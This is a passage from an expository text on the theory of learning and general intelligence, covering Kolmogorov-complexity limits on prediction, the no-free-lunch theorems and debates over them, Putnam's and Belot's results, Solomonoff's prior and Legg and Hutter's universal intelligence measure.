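| K(p) | Length of the shortest program for the classifier | 10,000 bits |
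| 2 log₂ K(p) | Cost of marking where that program ends | 27 bits |
| log₂(1/δ) | Allowance for the chance δ that the labels happen to be compressible | 20 bits, if δ is one in a million |
| c | A constant that depends on the programming language | small |
| ln 2 / n | Spreads the bits over the n labels and converts the units | 0.000000693 |

Ignoring c, the bracket is 10,047 bits, or about 0.01 bits per label. Every 10,000-bit classifier therefore has a loss of at least 0.99 bits, while the random guesser's loss is 1 bit. This agrees with the cap on accuracy, since a predictor that is right 55.9% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 55.9% has a loss of 0.99 bits. With a billion labels, a 10,000-bit classifier's loss is at least 0.99999 bits.

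The proof again turns prediction into compression. Arithmetic coding can store a label in about log₂(1/q) bits if the classifier gave that label probability q. Storing all n labels therefore takes at most two bits more than the classifier's total loss, measured in bits. Together with the classifier's program, these stored bits completely describe the labels to anyone who has the inputs. By the counting argument, randomly drawn labels almost never have a description much shorter than n log₂ C bits, so the total loss is almost always at least about n log₂ C bits minus the length of the program.

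The theorem covers every classifier, including those built after studying the labels. It also applies to the loss on those same labels, so a small classifier cannot even fit random labels it has already seen. Goldblum and colleagues add that the inequality behind the theorem also works in reverse. If a classifier beats chance on enough data, it provides a compressed version of the labels, which proves that they were not random.

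### Predictors as long as the table

Neither cap restricts a predictor whose program is as long as the table, because it can store every answer. Goldblum and colleagues mention that image-recognition networks can fit randomly labeled pictures. Storing 50,000 labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 16 million bits, almost a hundred times as many. Such a network can get every training label right and still do no better than chance on new ones.

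As inputs get longer, storing all of a function's outputs soon becomes impossible. An input of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, can take more than 10³⁰ different values. On an incompressible function of such inputs, a predictor of a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) could be at most about 50.00000005% accurate.

### Complexity and difficulty

The proof shows that incompressible tables are unpredictable, but not that complex tables in general are hard to predict or that simple ones are easy.

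*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* points out that sequences can have arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity and still be trivial to predict. One example is a block of 1,000 coin tosses repeated 1,000 times. The whole string has a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, and a longer block would make it higher. But a predictor that copies the bit from 1,000 places earlier gets everything after the first block right. Predictability depends on complexity relative to length, and this string is a million bits long.

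A table of answers can be partly predictable even when its complexity is close to its length. Suppose the answers follow a simple rule, except that a random 40% of them are reversed. The table's complexity is then about 97% of its length, but a predictor that uses the rule is right 60% of the time. If only 10% of the answers are reversed, the complexity is still almost half the length, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Hutter's example in Vice is the sequence 101010… with a few distorted bits. An ideal learner would predict that the alternation will continue with a little noise, without having to separate the pattern from the noise.

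Some functions from cryptography have short programs but seem impossible to predict in practice. Anyone who has the secret key to a pseudorandom function can compute it easily, but no efficient observer without the key can distinguish it from a function made by coin tosses. Goldberg and colleagues explain that pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

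A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key and 30-bit inputs has a table of more than a billion answers, but a much shorter program can compute it. A learner with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and keep those that fit its examples, and 150 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one. But no known method can predict the remaining answers better than chance and finish within the lifetime of the universe. Excluding the Kolmogorov-random functions would therefore not make all the others learnable, because real learners also fail on some functions with very short programs.

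### No proof that a given table is random

A table filled in by coin flips is almost always Kolmogorov-random, but nobody can prove that a particular long table is Kolmogorov-random. The impossibility of such a proof is a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and Shen gives a short proof of the theorem.

A program could go through all possible proofs in set theory, one after another, until it reaches a proof that some string has a complexity of more than a million bits, then print that string and stop. The program has to contain the axioms, the rules for checking a proof and the number one million, but by Shen's rough estimate these fit in 100,000 bits. If the program stopped, the string it printed would have a complexity of at most 100,000 bits, because the program itself is a description of the string. The statement it had found a proof of would then be false. So if set theory proves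 only true statements, it contains no such proof for any string. The same reasoning works for any number larger than the length of the program in bits.

The chance that a string of a million coin tosses has a complexity of 100,000 bits or less is therefore below 2⁻⁸⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹. Yet ordinary mathematics cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 100,000 bits. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* states the general result that only finitely many strings are provably incompressible, although the overwhelming majority are incompressible. On Shen's estimate, no function on inputs of 17 bits or more can be proved random, because its table has at least 131,072 answers.

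Chaitin also drew wider and more controversial philosophical conclusions from the theorem. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) calls the philosopher Panu Raatikainen's 1998 critique of them "devastating". The argument about general intelligence does not depend on these conclusions.

The argument does not depend on having a proven example of a random function, because the counting proof establishes how many there are without identifying any. But no procedure can determine for every function whether it is Kolmogorov-random, so nobody could exactly apply a definition of general intelligence as success on all functions except the random ones.

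### What "almost all" means

The phrase "almost all functions" refers to a count. That count gives a probability only if every function is equally likely, as when someone fills in the answer table by tossing a coin. The functions people encounter usually arise in other ways.

A program of ten megabytes or less has at most about 80 million bits, while a table of a function's outputs for all 30-bit inputs has more than a billion. Any function on 30-bit inputs that such a program can compute is therefore highly compressible. These functions make up less than one in 10 to the power of 299 million of all functions on 30-bit inputs, but they include every one that anyone has ever computed with a program of that size.

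Some functions that people meet in practice have no pattern. If a bank assigns PIN codes at random, no rule connects card numbers to codes, so the bank has to store the whole table. Goldblum and colleagues hold that such complex objects are rare in practice. The counting proof can neither support nor refute this, because it is a claim about the world.

Whether an agent is general can depend on how the functions are weighted, not only on how many of them are random. Suppose that 99.9998% of the functions in a set are Kolmogorov-random but carry only 10% of the weight, and that an agent does no better than chance on these but answers perfectly on the rest. Its generality, calculated as the weighted sum of its advantages, is about 0.45 out of a possible 0.5. With equal weights, the same agent's generality would be about 0.000001.

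## The no-free-lunch theorems and the assumption that all functions count equally

If every possible function has the same weight, every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs averages exactly 50%. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved versions of this in the early 1990s. Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) describes how a learner that performs well in some situations must perform equally badly in others. Wolpert called such results no-free-lunch theorems, a name he credits to David Haussler.

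### The theorem and its proof

If all functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of N inputs get equal weight, any learner's average accuracy on the unseen inputs is 1/2.

To prove this, we fix the inputs that the learner sees and the answers it gets. If U inputs remain, 2ᵁ functions fit those answers, one for each way of filling in the rest of the table. For any unseen input, half of these functions give 0 and half give 1, so any guess is right for exactly half of them. The learner's average accuracy on the unseen inputs is therefore 1/2. This is true whatever answers the learner has seen, so the average over all functions is also 1/2.

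Suppose a learner has seen a function's outputs for the first six three-bit inputs, 000 to 101, and they are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. It concludes that the function gives the last bit of the input, so it guesses 0 for 110 and 1 for 111. Four functions fit the six outputs, and their outputs for the last two inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The learner would get one, two, zero and one right, which is one on average. A learner that ignored the pattern and guessed 1 for both inputs would also average one.

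The proof doesn't depend on the learner's method, speed or program length, so it covers even learners that no computer could run. It does require that the examples be chosen without regard to the unseen answers. Wolpert's original version also covers functions whose answers are partly random, and cases where some inputs occur more often than others.

### Three days of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone gets a bowl of oatmeal and predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 2³, or 8, possible histories. A learner needs a prediction for each of seven situations: no bowls so far, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN, so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible learners.

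The table gives the number of wrong predictions for three of them. The two learners that base their predictions on yesterday's bowl predict T on the first morning.

| History | Always T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

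Each learner makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two on three, and three on one. The same is true of the other 125 learners, because a learner and its list of hits and misses together determine the history. For example, if the learner that repeats yesterday's result is right, then wrong, then right, the history must be TNN. There are eight possible lists and eight histories, so for any learner each list belongs to exactly one history. One list has no misses, three have one, three have two, and one has three.

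Someone who tosses a coin for each prediction has the same chances on any single history: 1/8 for no mistakes, 3/8 for one, 3/8 for two and 1/8 for three. So when all histories are weighted equally, any fixed method applied to a randomly chosen history gives the same spread of results as random guessing on a fixed history.

### Every success has a twin

Each function has a twin that gives the same answers on the seen inputs and the opposite answer on every unseen input. A learner sees the same examples from both functions and makes the same guesses, so every guess that is right for one is wrong for the other. If it is right on 80% of the unseen inputs for one function, it is right on 20% for the twin. It therefore scores above chance on exactly as many functions as it scores below chance. With ten unseen inputs, every learner that makes no random choices scores above 50% on 37.7% of the functions,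 below 50% on another 37.7%, and exactly 50% on the rest.

So under equal weighting, no learner's accuracy passes any of the four tests of generality. Its average advantage over chance is zero, it beats chance on at most half of the functions, it fails on the twin of every function it succeeds on, and its average is no higher than any other learner's. Likewise, if learner A is more accurate than learner B on a function, B is more accurate than A on that function's twin.

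The result for the majority test holds only if the learner sees the same inputs whatever the function is. Suppose instead that a function has three inputs, and that the learner sees the answer for one of them, picked at random, and guesses the opposite answer for the other two. On the functions 000 and 111 it is always wrong. On each of the other six functions, one answer differs from the other two. The learner sees that answer a third of the time and then gets both guesses right. Otherwise it gets one of two right, so its accuracy is 2/3. This learner beats chance on six of the eight functions, although its average over all eight is still 1/2. A learner that copied the answer it saw would be perfect on two functions and below chance on six. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, points out that the theorems allow one learner to do much better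 on a few functions while another does slightly better on many.

### The choice of score

The theorem holds for accuracy but not for every score. Wolpert proved it for scores he calls homogeneous. *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2023), describes a score as homogeneous if the number of answers that give each loss is the same for every prediction. Accuracy on a yes-or-no question meets this condition because either guess has a loss of 0 for one answer and 1 for the other. The averages are equal even under the weaker condition that the losses for the possible answers add up to the same total for every prediction.

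Here are four scores for a predictor that always gives its favoured answer a probability of 90%, and for the random guesser, which gives each answer 50%. When all functions count equally, the favoured answer is right half the time.

| Score | Loss when right, at 90% | Loss when wrong, at 90% | Average loss at 90% | Average loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
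| Distance between probability and answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square of that distance | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic loss, in bits | 0.15 | 3.32 | 1.74 | 1 |

Under logarithmic loss, a predictor that gives its favoured answer a probability q loses on average

−½ log₂(q(1 − q)) bits

The product q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only when q is 1/2. So the random guesser loses 1 bit per answer, and every other predictor loses more on average. A predictor at 60% loses an average of 1.03 bits, and one at 99% loses 3.33. Learners therefore don't all score the same when all functions count equally, and the best one always assigns probability 1/2 to each answer. Its generality is 0, and every other learner's is negative.

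### The average and the typical function

Unlike the counting proof, which shows that almost all individual functions are Kolmogorov-random, the theorem is only about an average. A learner's scores on individual functions could still be far from the 50% average. With only one unseen input, for example, a learner is right on half of the functions and wrong on the other half. With many unseen inputs, it scores close to 50% on nearly all functions, because the share of functions on which it makes any given number of errors equals a coin tosser's chance of making that many, as in the oatmeal example.

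Each learner could still do well on its own set of exceptions, but all short predictors fail on the same incompressible functions. The no-free-lunch theorem, however, applies to predictors of any length and holds exactly even for eight-bit tables.

Tiny losses on most functions can also be enough to offset a large gain on a few. If a learner gained 50 percentage points on one of 524,288 functions, it would have to lose an average of only about 0.0001 points on each of the others.

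### The case against equal weighting

Giving every function the same weight means assuming that a separate coin toss decides each answer. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), Rao, Gordon and Spears accept Schaffer's law but argue that adding up performance with equal weights is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, where learning is impossible.

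Suppose breakfast has been tasty on 1,000 mornings in a row. If all possible histories count equally, the chance that it will be tasty tomorrow is still 1/2, because the history in which the streak continues has the same weight as the one in which it ends. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount that George Boole noticed this in 1854 for balls drawn from a bag, and that Rudolf Carnap rejected equal weighting for this reason in 1950. Carnap, who tried to work out exactly how evidence should change probabilities, thought equal weighting contradicted the basic principle of all inductive reasoning.

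Another way to treat possibilities equally, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to give the same weight to each possible number of tasty mornings. In the three-day example, zero, one, two and three tasty mornings would each get 1/4. TTT and NNN would then have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six histories 1/12 each. After two tasty mornings, the chance of a third would be 3/4, and after 1,000 tasty mornings, the chance of another would be 1,001/1,002. With these weights, the learner that repeats yesterday's result makes 1.17 mistakes on average over the three days, and the learner that predicts the opposite makes 1.83.

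Wolpert defends equal weights for whole patterns by appealing to physics. Statistical mechanics gives the same probability to every arrangement of the spins in a magnet, for example, and not to every possible number of spins that point up, and thousands of experiments support this. Wolpert takes Schurz to favour the Laplacean weighting. Schurz denies this and replies that the experiments are irrelevant because they concern the objective probabilities of physical states, while the dispute is about how much to believe in each possible history before there is any evidence. Physics cannot support Wolpert's position on that question, because physicists learned from experience where equal probabilities work.

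Schurz's own objection is that equal weighting gives zero probability to the set of infinite sequences in which good prediction methods do better than bad ones in the long run. There are uncountably many such sequences, and Schurz sees no reason to exclude them before looking at any data.

### Wolpert's reading of the theorems

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes equal weighting as a tool for comparing learners, not as a claim that all functions are equally likely. Wolpert starts from a formula for expected performance that adds up one product for each function. In each product, one factor depends only on the learner and the other only on the world. The formula for generality has the same form, with advantage(A, f) as the learner's factor and weight(f) as the world's. Because the advantages add up to zero over all functions, a learner beats chance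 only if the larger weights fall on functions where it has an advantage, which Wolpert calls being aligned with the world.

Pointing out that functions in the real world are not equally likely is therefore not enough. The unequal weights could favour the functions a learner is good at, but they could also favour the twins of those functions. Wolpert supports this with a theorem that every learner again has the same performance when averaged evenly over all possible weightings. Loosely speaking, as many weightings favour learner A over learner B as the reverse. The theorem holds because, by symmetry, every function has the same average weight over all weightings, which brings back equal weighting.

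Schurz objects that this only moves the assumption from functions to weightings, since averaging evenly over weightings treats them all as equally probable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree. The objection is correct, so the theorem about weightings cannot independently support equal weighting. But the objection does not justify any particular alternative.

Wolpert's best-known example concerns cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learners. A researcher sets aside some of the examples, trains each learner on the rest, and picks the learner that best predicts the ones set aside. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the learner that predicts them worst. Suppose one learner always predicts the more common answer in its examples and the other always predicts the less common answer. On a function whose answer is always 1, cross-validation picks the first learner and is right on every unseen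 input, while anti-cross-validation is always wrong. On a function that is 1 on the seen inputs and 0 everywhere else, anti-cross-validation is right on every unseen input.

Wolpert regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which scientists judge theories by how well they predict new experiments. Researchers argue about whether to prefer simple or smooth functions, but nobody argues for anti-cross-validation, which chooses the model that predicts held-out data worst. Yet Wolpert says nobody has written down the assumption about the world that would justify preferring cross-validation.

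Wolpert argued in 1996 that the users of a learner would have to show that the true weighting of functions favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert has to justify equal weighting, because his claim that all learners are equivalent depends on it, and that he gave no good reason to adopt it. They also doubt that probabilities of functions make sense here. If these are degrees of belief, there is no particular reason to make them equal, and if they are chances, someone would have to explain what process assigns functions to learners.

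The weights in a definition of general intelligence can express how much each problem matters, so they need not be probabilities. Equal weights are then only one option, and a poor one, because they give every learner a generality of zero or less. Failure under equal weighting therefore does not show that general intelligence is impossible, but Wolpert's demand for a reason to prefer other weights remains unanswered.

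### Hume and Goodman

The demand resembles an argument by David Hume. Logic cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, because supposing that it won't involves no contradiction. Experience cannot show it either, because any inference from past cases to future ones already assumes it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the theorems to the part about logic. Every learner fails on some possible functions, so mathematics alone cannot prove that it will succeed.

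Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems formalise a different puzzle, Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, but the two descriptions disagree about the unexamined ones. Twin functions likewise agree on every seen input and disagree on every unseen one. Telling a learner to continue the pattern does not help it choose between them, because the data fit both.

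### Putnam's construction

Some results of this kind need no weighting. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to defeat any computable predictor, meaning any computer program that sees a sequence one bit at a time and guesses the next bit.

1. Ask the predictor for its guess before it has seen anything, and make the first bit the opposite.
2. Show it the first bit, ask for its next guess, and make the second bit the opposite.
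3. Continue in this way forever.

The predictor is wrong about every bit of the sequence. But a program can produce the sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each guess, so the sequence is not random. A second predictor that uses this program gets every bit right.

A predictor can guess whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It is always wrong on a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its guess. It first guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. Now there is a tie and it guesses 0, so the third bit is 1. The resulting sequence is 101010…, which is easy to continue.

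*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) shows how to extend the predictor to handle the sequence that defeated it, by combining it with a new predictor that gets that sequence right. The combined predictor counts its mistakes, following the old predictor while the count is even and the new one while it is odd. If either of the two eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence, so does the combination. But Putnam's construction also produces a sequence that defeats the combined predictor, which can then be extended in the same way, so no computable predictor is the best one.

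Putnam's result shows that even if a definition of generality excluded random functions and counted only computable sequences, no computable predictor could learn them all. The sequence that defeats a given predictor is highly compressible, because the program that generates it is only slightly longer than the predictor's own.

A limit on computing time changes this. Belot reports a theorem by Jānis Bārzdiņš that one computable predictor can learn every sequence in a set if and only if some computable limit on running time covers them all. For example, one predictor could learn every sequence whose nth bit some program can compute within n² steps. Any sequence that defeats this predictor lies outside that limit. Whether such sequences matter depends on which problems an agent has to solve.

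### The worst case for learning from examples

In their textbook on machine learning, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a similar theorem for learners that get randomly drawn examples of a function. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the result, if the number of examples is at most half the number of possible inputs, for every learner there is a situation in which its expected error is at least 1/4 but another learner makes no errors.

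The proof uses equal weighting as a tool, much as Wolpert recommends. The examples are drawn evenly from all the inputs, and the learner sees at most half of the inputs. On average over all functions, it is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, which gives an average error of at least 1/4 over all inputs. At least one function must therefore have an error of 1/4 or more. The conclusion is only that such a function exists, so it holds whatever weights the functions have.

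The successful learner can be one that ignores its examples and always outputs the right function, so the theorem provides no practical way to improve on a learner. It shows that every learner has an inductive bias that makes it fail on some functions that a learner with a different bias would handle.

### How rare success is

A single failure among so many functions might not matter much, so Belot compares all of a predictor's successes with all of its failures on infinite sequences of bits.

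Suppose a predictor succeeds on an infinite sequence of bits if it eventually stops making mistakes. If it makes no mistakes after the thousandth bit, the first thousand bits and the predictor together determine the whole sequence. So, for a given predictor, a finite string determines each sequence it succeeds on. Finite strings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but infinite sequences cannot, so the predictor fails on a larger infinity of sequences than it succeeds on.

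A more lenient standard allows mistakes to go on forever as long as their share shrinks toward zero. A predictor then has as many successes as failures by this way of counting, so Belot uses a measure of size from topology. Two players take turns adding bits to a sequence, as many as they like each time. A set of sequences is *meagre* if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. The sequences on which a predictor succeeds form a meagre set. If there are 500 bits after the first player's turn, the second player adds 500 more that the predictor gets wrong. By doing the same every turn, the second player repeatedly brings the share of mistakes to at least half, so it never shrinks to zero.

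Belot extends the result to forecasters that give probabilities and adapts it to computable predictors of computable sequences. Each predictor also has an "evil twin" that reverses every guess and fails on every sequence on which the original succeeds.

But a meagre set can still be probable. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, half of the tosses will almost certainly come up heads in the long run. Yet the set of sequences with this property is meagre, because the second player could keep adding long runs of heads. Belot's results don't depend on a weighting, so they can't be used to estimate how often a predictor will succeed in practice.

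### Learners that take a model as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no learner can succeed on every problem from data alone, but they argue that many standard methods also use a model supplied by the user. This model, such as a list of candidate rules, contains the user's assumptions about the problem. Such a method should therefore be judged by how well it uses whatever model it is given.

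One such method picks the candidate rule that makes the fewest errors on the examples. If the examples and the later test questions come independently from the same source, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln(number of candidates) / (2 × number of examples))

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 0.019. If the best candidate is wrong 5% of the time, the method is wrong at most 6.9% of the time on average. The guarantee holds for every function, so it doesn't depend on how functions are weighted. The reverse method, which picks the candidate with the most errors, has an error rate within 1.9 percentage points of the worst candidate's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an aberration to say that the two methods are equally justified.

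This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. Under equal weighting and with many inputs, nearly every candidate is wrong about half the time, so it makes no difference whether a method ends up near the best candidate or the worst. In this example, the reverse method can have the lower expected error only if the best and worst candidates differ by less than 3.8 points, in which case the model is of little use to either method.

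Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind hold the function fixed, although nobody knows it, and average over possible sets of examples, although the user knows which examples came up. He also objects that they count inputs the learner has already seen. This matters little when there are many inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and a million examples, including seen inputs changes the expected error by less than one in a million. The objection to averaging over examples is part of a long dispute between Bayesian statisticians and their opponents, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not settle.

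Their view draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. An astronomer and a doctor can rely on different assumptions and defend each on its own merits.

Schurz's proposal, meta-induction, combines the predictions of a pool of predictors and gives more weight to those with better records. In the long run, it is guaranteed to do as well as the best predictor in the pool on any sequence, even if the future does not resemble the past. Wolpert accepts such guarantees but denies that they solve Hume's problem, because its average accuracy over all sequences is still 50%. The pool also serves as a model, since meta-induction has no such guarantee against predictors outside it.

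Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss several difficulties for their own view. One is that picking the rule with the fewest past errors is not neutral, because it assumes that past errors are a guide to future ones. They answer that this assumption follows from the condition that examples and test questions come from the same source, and that this condition is part of the problem the method is meant to solve. The user then has to defend the condition as one more assumption.

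Modern neural networks are a harder case. A large network can represent almost any function, so the choice of network rules out very little. Many settings of its parameters fit the training examples perfectly, and the training procedure tends to find ones that are simple in some sense. Much of the inductive bias therefore comes from how the training procedure interacts with the network, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that nobody can cleanly separate the method from the model.

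They also concede that a justification relative to a model does not justify the model itself. Any defence of the model will rest on earlier inferences, which have assumptions of their own, and this leads back to Hume's problem. A rule for choosing models would not end the regress either. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that any procedure for deciding whether a framework is adequate raises the same question about its own adequacy.

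This matters in practice for general intelligence. A statistician can choose a model for each new problem and give it to the learner, but a general agent has to find its own models. Any fixed method for finding them combines with the learner to form a data-only learner, which turns data into predictions with a bias that suits some problems and not others.

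## Weighting problems by simplicity

A definition of generality needs a weighting that covers every kind of problem, and the best-known proposal is to weight problems by simplicity. A problem's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter apply this idea to all computable environments, including those that respond partly at random. A larger set would include environments that no computer could present to an agent, and most of those would have too little structure to learn from. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight.

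Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that weights with a finite total must approach zero as the problems become more complex. Only finitely many problems have a description shorter than, say, 1,000 bits, and the remaining weight is divided among infinitely many others. Every such weighting therefore favours simplicity in the long run. However, this does not determine how fast the weights fall, and a weighting can still give half of the total to one complicated problem.

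### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, published a weighting by simplicity in 1964. Suppose someone feeds a universal computer a program made of coin tosses. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

A particular ten-bit program turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, because all ten tosses have to match its bits. No program may be the beginning of another, since otherwise the probabilities could add up to more than 1.

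In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) compares two C programs. One prints 1s forever and is 28 characters long. The other prints the digits of π and would be at least ten times as long. At eight bits a character, the first is 224 bits long and the second at least 2,240, so coin tosses produce the first at least 2²⁰¹⁶ times as often.

To predict the next bit after x, Solomonoff's method divides the prior of the longer string by the prior of the shorter one:

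probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

A nearly equivalent method averages the predictions of all computable sources, weighting each by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the source's shortest description. Legg illustrates this kind of averaging with three theories about a coin, that it always lands tails, is fair, or always lands heads, and gives each an initial weight of 1/3. Four heads in a row rule out the first theory. A fair coin had a 1/16 chance of producing them and an always-heads coin was certain to, so the weights of those two theories become 1/17 and 16/17. The probability of another head is then 1/17 × 1/2 + 16/17, or 33/34.

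Weighting theories equally works in this example, but the result depends on how people divide the possibilities. "Fair" gets a weight of 1/3 if the theories are "biased towards heads", "biased towards tails" and "fair", but 1/2 if they are just "biased" and "fair". Simplicity weighting is less sensitive to such choices, because translating a description from one language into another changes its length by only a limited number of bits.

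### The bound on prediction errors

Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, states the main result about the prior. Let a computable source produce a sequence of bits, and let k be the length in bits of the source's shortest description. At each step, take the difference between the true probability of a 1 and the predicted probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

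½ × k × ln 2 ≈ 0.35k

The proof takes three steps.

1. The average over all sources includes the true one with a weight of 2^(−k). It therefore gives every string at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the true source gives it.
2. So the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the true source by at most k bits.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected squared difference at each step is at most 0.35 times the expected extra loss at that step. Adding up the steps gives 0.35k.

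If k is 1,000, the expected total is at most 347. A difference of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor is off by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 bits, even if the sequence has trillions. The bound does not restrict when these errors happen.

For a Kolmogorov-random string of N bits, k is about N, so the bound is about 0.35N. The random guesser is off by 0.5 on every bit, for a total squared error of 0.25N. Since the bound is larger than this, it doesn't guarantee better predictions than random guessing on random strings.

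The theorem assumes that the source is computable. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) regards this as an inductive assumption like any other, though an unusually broad one. Calling it universal requires believing that nature produces only computable patterns, and Sterkenburg finds this claim hard to evaluate.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* extends the same weights from predictors to agents that act:

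universal intelligence of A = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(A, μ)

K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes environment μ. V(A, μ) is the total reward that agent A can expect in μ. The measure includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. It is the same as the formula for generality with weight 2^(−K(μ)), except that it does not subtract a random agent's score.

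The argument for these weights is that intelligent agents use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that likewise rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simpler rule.

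In this example, the program lengths and scores are invented:

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the same button every time | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Win at chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the chess program has a higher average than the learner, 0.60 against 0.57. With simplicity weights, the learner scores 0.138 and the chess program 0.063. Describing the rules of chess would actually take far more than ten bits, so skill at chess would count for even less.

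Legg and Hutter rank several agents in this way. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below an agent that merely records which actions have earned rewards. An agent that also remembers its previous action does better still, because it can learn to alternate between buttons. Planning ahead improves an agent further. On a playground slide, for example, an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect 16 times the resting reward on the next step. An agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb.

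AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, a procedure that no computer can run exactly.

### A free lunch, but a small one

If all functions get equal weight, every learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove that this changes when simpler functions get more weight. They weight all yes-or-no functions of n-bit inputs by a version of Solomonoff's prior whose weights add up to exactly 1. The learner sees all the answers except a fixed number, say ten. If n is large enough, some learner has an average error below 1/2.

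The proof uses a crude learner. If all the answers it has seen are 1, it guesses 1 for the others. Otherwise it follows one fixed policy, either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1. Exactly one of these policies is right about each answer, so the better of the two has an average error of at most 1/2.

The learner gains its advantage from the function that is 1 everywhere. This function has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed level however large the table gets. With ten unseen inputs, 1,023 other functions are 1 on every input the learner has seen and 0 on at least one it hasn't. Their combined weight shrinks towards zero as the table grows, because their programs also have to specify where the 0s are. If the constant function has a weight of 0.001 and the other 1,023 have a combined weight of 0.00001, the proof guarantees an average error of at most 49.95%.

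Lattimore and Hutter call their result "unfortunately extremely weak". They also note that unequal weights do not always produce a free lunch, because some are symmetrical enough to leave all learners tied.

Preferring simple functions can also go badly wrong if the examples are badly chosen. Take the 16 inputs from 0000 to 1111, and let the right answer be the first bit. If the learner sees only the answers for the first eight inputs, they are all 0. The simplest function that fits is probably the one that is always 0, and it is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. If coin tosses decide which answers the learner sees, it will very likely see some 1s and find the right rule. (With only 16 inputs, which function is simplest depends heavily on the reference machine. Lattimore and Hutter expect this problem to disappear with more than 1,000 inputs and a natural machine.)

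For randomly chosen examples they prove a much stronger result about a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with what it has seen. If the examples cover only a small part of a large table, its share of errors on the unseen inputs is at most about

2 × complexity of the function / number of examples

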